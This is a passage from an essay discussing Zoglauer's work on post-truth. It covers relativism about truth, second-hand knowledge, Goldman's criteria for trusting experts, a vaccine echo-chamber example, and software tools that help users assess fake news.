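But people can disagree about what counts as a good test. Suppose Save Our Pool decides that any document from a public office is worthless, including the council's denial and the land register. A perspectival realist can still say that the group's claim is false, but to say that its members are reasoning badly, she needs a standard that isn't just part of her own perspective. She might point out that they trusted the land register when they bought their houses. That would persuade many people, but someone could consistently have distrusted it then too.

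Natalie Ashton (2020), in *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism*, describes perspectival realism as an attempt to make room for situated knowledge, which depends on the knower's place in history and culture, without accepting *epistemic relativism*, the view that justification is relative. Her title leaves open whether some such relativism might be acceptable. Perspectival realism is enough for Zoglauer to reject relativism about truth, but it isn't clear that it also defeats relativism about justification. If it doesn't, he can say that his opponents are wrong but can't always show that they are unreasonable.

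### Is post-factual thinking to blame?

The publisher's description of *Constructed truths* blames post-factual thinking for the truth crisis, which goes further than the abstract of Zoglauer's essay. Others had made similar accusations before. In *Mehr Öffentlichkeit wagen!*, Romy Jaster describes how critics blamed the postmodernists almost as soon as they had proclaimed the post-factual age. The postmodernists had supposedly all taught that truth depends on power, language and worldview.

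The media scholar Bernhard Pörksen (2018), in *Die neuen Wahrheitskriege*, thinks such critics misjudge how much theories of knowledge influence politics because they are preoccupied with specialised academic problems. He argues that Trump and Putin use scepticism and mistrust of truth merely as tools to pursue their own interests and ideologies. Pörksen has a stake in the argument, since he and the constructivist Heinz von Foerster wrote *Wahrheit ist die Erfindung eines Lügners* ("Truth Is the Invention of a Liar"), a title Wingert singles out as a relativist slogan. But he is right that politicians were lying long before constructivism existed.

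Duben suggested that post-truth thinking is a virus from the philosophy journals. Fuller, Zoglauer's opponent, offers an account of how it could have spread beyond them. He says that academics teach the people who later act on their interpretations, and that social media now let everyone "enact postmodernism in their everyday life". Fuller therefore seems to agree with Zoglauer about the cause and to disagree only about whether to regret it. But he gives no evidence that Trump's voters, or the people who write Trump's speeches, got their ideas from seminars.

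Academic theory has clearly entered a public dispute about science at least once. Lynch reports that Fuller used the symmetry principle to try to rehabilitate intelligent design as a serious scientific contender. But Lynch puts most of the blame on counter-experts, mainly physicists, who allied with companies that opposed regulation and attacked the consensus in fields outside their own. Such people need not be relativists, because they can do their damage by claiming to have better science.

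The sociologist Nils Kumkar suspects that unorthodox beliefs about reality are not much more widespread than they used to be. In his account, the crisis is a shock to the institutions that observe and report on society, which have noticed how little difference their knowledge makes in political conflicts. This fits the feed experiments, most of which found little or no change in what people believed. If Kumkar is right, refuting relativism would do little about the crisis, because a government can ignore a report without disputing it.

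Some critics would drop the term "post-truth" because they think it oversimplifies how truth and politics are related and even encourages authoritarianism. It could do so by leading people to believe that facts used to settle political questions. They may then welcome a leader who promises to restore the rule of facts and treats opposition as ignorance. Zoglauer could give up the term without losing much, because his argument against truth relativism doesn't depend on whether people respected facts more in the past.

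Zoglauer's best reply, though he is not known to have made it, is that relativism matters mainly for its effect on the people who ought to object to lies. Even if Pörksen is right that Trump uses doubt only as a tool, the tool works better on an audience that has half accepted that everyone has their own truth. A journalist who accepts this may report a false claim and its correction as two points of view. Trump need not have heard of constructivism for this version of the charge to be true. But it is a claim about psychology, so it needs evidence, such as a study of whether people who hold relativist views are slower to condemn a politician they have caught lying.

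## What does he ask of readers, experts and platforms?

In the last chapter of *Konstruierte Wahrheiten*, Zoglauer asks whether people who look up a fact online really know it. Gunnar Wolf's review, *Constructed truths*, gives Zoglauer's questions but not his answers, so anyone relying on it has to infer most of what he expects of a responsible reader. People can learn a great deal second-hand, but being careful isn't enough to protect someone who has learned to trust the wrong sources.

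### Information and knowledge

A reader who sees a true sentence on a screen has information, but not necessarily knowledge. Neuberger, Bartsch and colleagues, in *Der digitale Wandel der Wissensordnung*, cite the classical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The reader may not believe the sentence, or she may believe it without justification, only because it came first in the search results, when the next result contradicted it and she had no reason to prefer either.

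A further problem is that a belief can be true by luck. Suppose a pharmacy's website lists the closing time as six. The owner last updated the site years ago, has changed the hours twice since, and happened to go back to six last week. A customer who reads the site has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that she knows when the pharmacy closes, because the site would have shown six whatever the hours were.

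Being able to look something up normally falls short of knowing it. Someone who has never heard of Ulaanbaatar can find the capital of Mongolia on her phone in seconds, but she doesn't know the answer until she looks it up.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made this boundary less sharp in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook in which he writes everything he learns. They argued that Otto believes the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street even before he opens the notebook, much as other people believe things they are not thinking about. But Otto consults the notebook constantly, trusts it automatically and accepted its contents in the past. A web page that someone has never read doesn't meet these conditions, so even this generous view doesn't make the whole internet part of what she knows.

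### The patient with a search engine

Zoglauer asks about amateurs who search medical databases for treatments as well as diagnoses. A made-up example shows how such a search can go wrong even when the database is right.

A man with tingling fingers reads in a reputable database that 90% of people with a rare nerve disease have this symptom, and concludes that he probably has the disease. But only 10 people in 100,000 have it, and 9 of them have tingling fingers. A trapped nerve is much more common, affecting 1,000 people in 100,000. Even if only 30% of them have tingling fingers, that is 300 people. The man's tingling is therefore about 33 times as likely to come from a trapped nerve as from the rare disease.

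Everything he read was true, but he mistook the share of people with the disease who have the symptom for the share of people with the symptom who have the disease. A doctor would also examine his hand and ask about things he had not thought to look up, such as whether the tingling wakes him at night.

A reader's ability to judge sources is also limited. They can probably tell that a university hospital is a better source than an anonymous forum, but they may not notice that the hospital's figures come from a specialist clinic where other doctors had sent the most serious cases.

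The treatment is riskier still. A page that recommends ibuprofen for pain may be accurate, but a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin can bleed dangerously if he adds ibuprofen. His reading may justify believing that a drug works for an illness without justifying the belief that it is safe for him.

A defender of second-hand knowledge would answer that none of these problems comes from the knowledge being second-hand. The man's doctor did not run the drug trials or map the nerves of the arm herself, and she relies on a technician for the blood test. Nearly everyone knows their own date of birth only because others told them. Neuberger and colleagues point out that much of what people in modern societies know comes from communication rather than their own experience.

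If a competent doctor correctly tells the man that he has a trapped nerve, he then knows it, even though he understands no more about nerves than before. He would need medical understanding to make the diagnosis himself, but not to learn it from the doctor. He can also use a search engine for more modest tasks, such as finding out that two medicines shouldn't be taken together or that he should see a doctor today about a symptom.

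This answer seems right. It means the important question for readers is usually whom they are relying on, rather than whether they have seen something for themselves.

### What a responsible reader could do

Neuberger and colleagues explain why readers now face this question more often. The audience of the traditional mass media could leave the checking to journalists, but online, checking may come after publication or not at all. Readers have therefore taken over some of the editor's work. This gives them more *epistemic responsibility*, the duty to take care in forming, checking and passing on beliefs.

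Neither Wolf nor the publisher reports any rules that Zoglauer gives readers, but some advice can be inferred from his other views. If a group's belief doesn't make a claim true, a reader shouldn't accept the claim merely because her group believes it, or excuse herself from checking it by calling it "true for me". Zoglauer also thinks that scepticism about science helps to bring about a post-truth society, so he would presumably want her to give virologists more credit than Steve Fuller would, given Fuller's "anti-expertise".

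But no reader has time to check everything. In *Wiedza z drugiej ręki i metodyczna nieufność* ("Second-Hand Knowledge and Methodical Distrust"), Leszczyński (2022) finds it difficult to say what would be sufficient reason to believe someone else's opinion, and suggests that we might look for minimum criteria for distrusting it instead.

For health advice, such criteria might include that the page names no author, that the author sells the remedy, or that the cited study is about something else. A reader can check the first two in a minute. But a page can pass all these tests and still be wrong, so they are better for ruling out sources than for choosing among the rest.

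Readers also have a duty to the people they share information with. The man with tingling fingers mainly endangers himself if he believes his own diagnosis, but if he posts it as advice in a group of 500 people, some of them may rely on it without being able to see how he arrived at it. Due care would require him to check it with someone competent first, or at least to say that he hasn't.

### Careful and still wrong

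An echo chamber is a harder test of this advice. Suppose Karin belongs to a group that believes Covid vaccines cause infertility. Its members have taught her that health authorities and medical journals are corrupt, and have recommended a few doctors they consider honest. Before she shares the claim, she finds it on three websites, follows the footnotes and confirms that the main author has a medical degree. She also reads the health ministry's denial, which the group had told her to expect.

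Karin has heard the other side but has learned to distrust it, like people in the echo chambers C. Thi Nguyen describes, so further checking makes her more certain.

Neuberger and colleagues judge how rationally people check claims by how thorough they are and how open they are to either result. Karin is more thorough than most people. She may also be fairly open, since she would drop the claim if one of her doctors withdrew it. But they also take thoroughness to include using the best available methods, and she doesn't use them. She can't easily see this problem, because she learned which methods to distrust from the same people who taught her whom to trust.

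It is hard to call her irresponsible. She has put in more effort than most people who correctly believe that the vaccines don't cause infertility, many of whom took a doctor's word for it. If responsibility instead means relying on good sources, it depends partly on luck, because nobody chooses all the people who teach them whom to trust. Zoglauer can say that her belief is false without blaming her for it. She becomes easier to blame if she ignores evidence against her sources that she is able to recognise.

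In *New experts on the web?*, Mößner describes people who deliberately ignored virologists' and physicians' advice on reducing infections during the pandemic, and treats this as one example of a "crisis of expertise". Karin ignores such advice too, but she trusts other experts instead. Telling her to trust the experts would be useless because she thinks she already does.

### What a layperson can check

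In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two people who both claim to be experts and contradict each other. He suggested looking at each one's arguments, interests, biases and track record, at whether other experts agree with them, and at what qualified third parties think of the two.

A layperson often can't judge the premises of a technical argument, but she can see whether one expert answers objections while the other repeats himself. This is weak evidence, because some people are better at debating. Karin would also have to watch a real exchange between her doctor and a critic rather than rely on her group's summary of one.

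Third-party judgments such as degrees and professional posts don't help Karin much, because she thinks the institutions that award them are corrupt. But she might notice that she counted a medical degree in her own doctor's favour. She can also apply the test of interests more evenly. She knows that vaccine manufacturers make money from vaccines, but she may never have asked whether her doctor makes money from supplements.

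Agreement among experts is easy to misjudge. Goldman argued that a follower who would repeat a guru's claim whether or not it was true adds nothing to the evidence for it. Suppose experts endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and reject the rest. Karin starts out undecided and finds three doctors for her claim and two against it. If all five reached their views independently, each supporter multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by four and each opponent divides them by four, which leaves odds of 4 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 80%. But if two of the supporters copied the third, only one of the three counts, and the odds become 4 to 1 against, or a probability of 20%.

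Karin's group could reply that most doctors also repeat official guidelines without checking them. This is partly true, so a thousand doctors who agree are not a thousand independent witnesses. But a doctor's agreement is still evidence, even if it isn't completely independent, as long as she would be less likely to agree if the guideline were wrong. A doctor who would probably notice and object if a guideline were harming her patients meets that condition.

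Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a layperson's best evidence about whom to trust. A layperson can't follow the calculations behind an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, but she can see whether it happens. If Karin's doctor predicted in 2021 that most vaccinated people would be dead within three years, she can check whether her vaccinated neighbours are still alive, without trusting a ministry or a journal.

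Many medical claims are harder to test. If a vaccine raised the risk of some illness from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, Karin would never notice the difference among the people she knows. Her group may also have an explanation ready when a prediction fails. Goldman's criteria can therefore help her only if she is willing to apply them to her own side.

Nguyen puts more hope in outsiders who earn the trust of people in an echo chamber. His example is Derek Black, who was raised to be a leader of American white nationalism. Black began to turn away from the movement after a Jewish fellow student invited Black to Shabbat dinners. An outsider whom Karin trusted might get her to look at her doctor's record when a stranger with the same evidence could not.

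Experts can make themselves easier to check by saying who pays them, answering their critics in public and making some predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. These suggestions follow from Goldman's criteria, but Zoglauer is not known to demand them.

### Aids for users

Neither Wolf nor the publisher's descriptions of *Constructed truths* and the 2025 edition of Zoglauer's book mention any rules he proposes for platforms, though the book may contain some. Other contributors to *Truth and Fake in the Post-Factual Digital Age*, which he co-edited, describe tools that could help users.

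Katrin Hartwig and Christian Reuter compare black-box programs, which don't show users how they reach a verdict, with white-box programs, which do. They find that black-box programs detect fake news much more accurately. White-box programs look promising for avoiding *reactance*, people's tendency to resist when they feel someone is telling them what to think. Hartwig and Reuter developed TrustyTweet, a white-box browser plugin that displays politically neutral warnings to help users of Twitter, now X, assess tweets for themselves.

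The more accurate program may not be the more useful one for someone like Karin. If a black-box program labelled her claim false, she would have to trust the company that built it, which she might well add to her list of corrupt institutions. She could check the reasons behind a white-box warning herself. But if the program based its warnings on style, such as too many capital letters, it would miss a calm, well-footnoted article by her doctor.

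Albert Pritzkau and Ulrich Schade discuss under what conditions software can automatically detect fake news, or at least attach a warning to suspicious posts. The tool they describe works only for a limited range of topics.

NewsDeps, a program by Felix Hamborg and colleagues, could help with the problem of copied opinions. It measures how similar news articles are, using methods from language processing and plagiarism detection. It then arranges the articles by date and links them with lines whose width depends on their similarity, so a reader can see which earlier article a later one probably draws on. Hamborg and colleagues tried it in a case study with two real-world scenarios. A similar map of Karin's three websites might show her that two of them had copied their text from the third. It would not show her that the third was wrong, and it could miss a writer who had reworded the same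 claim.
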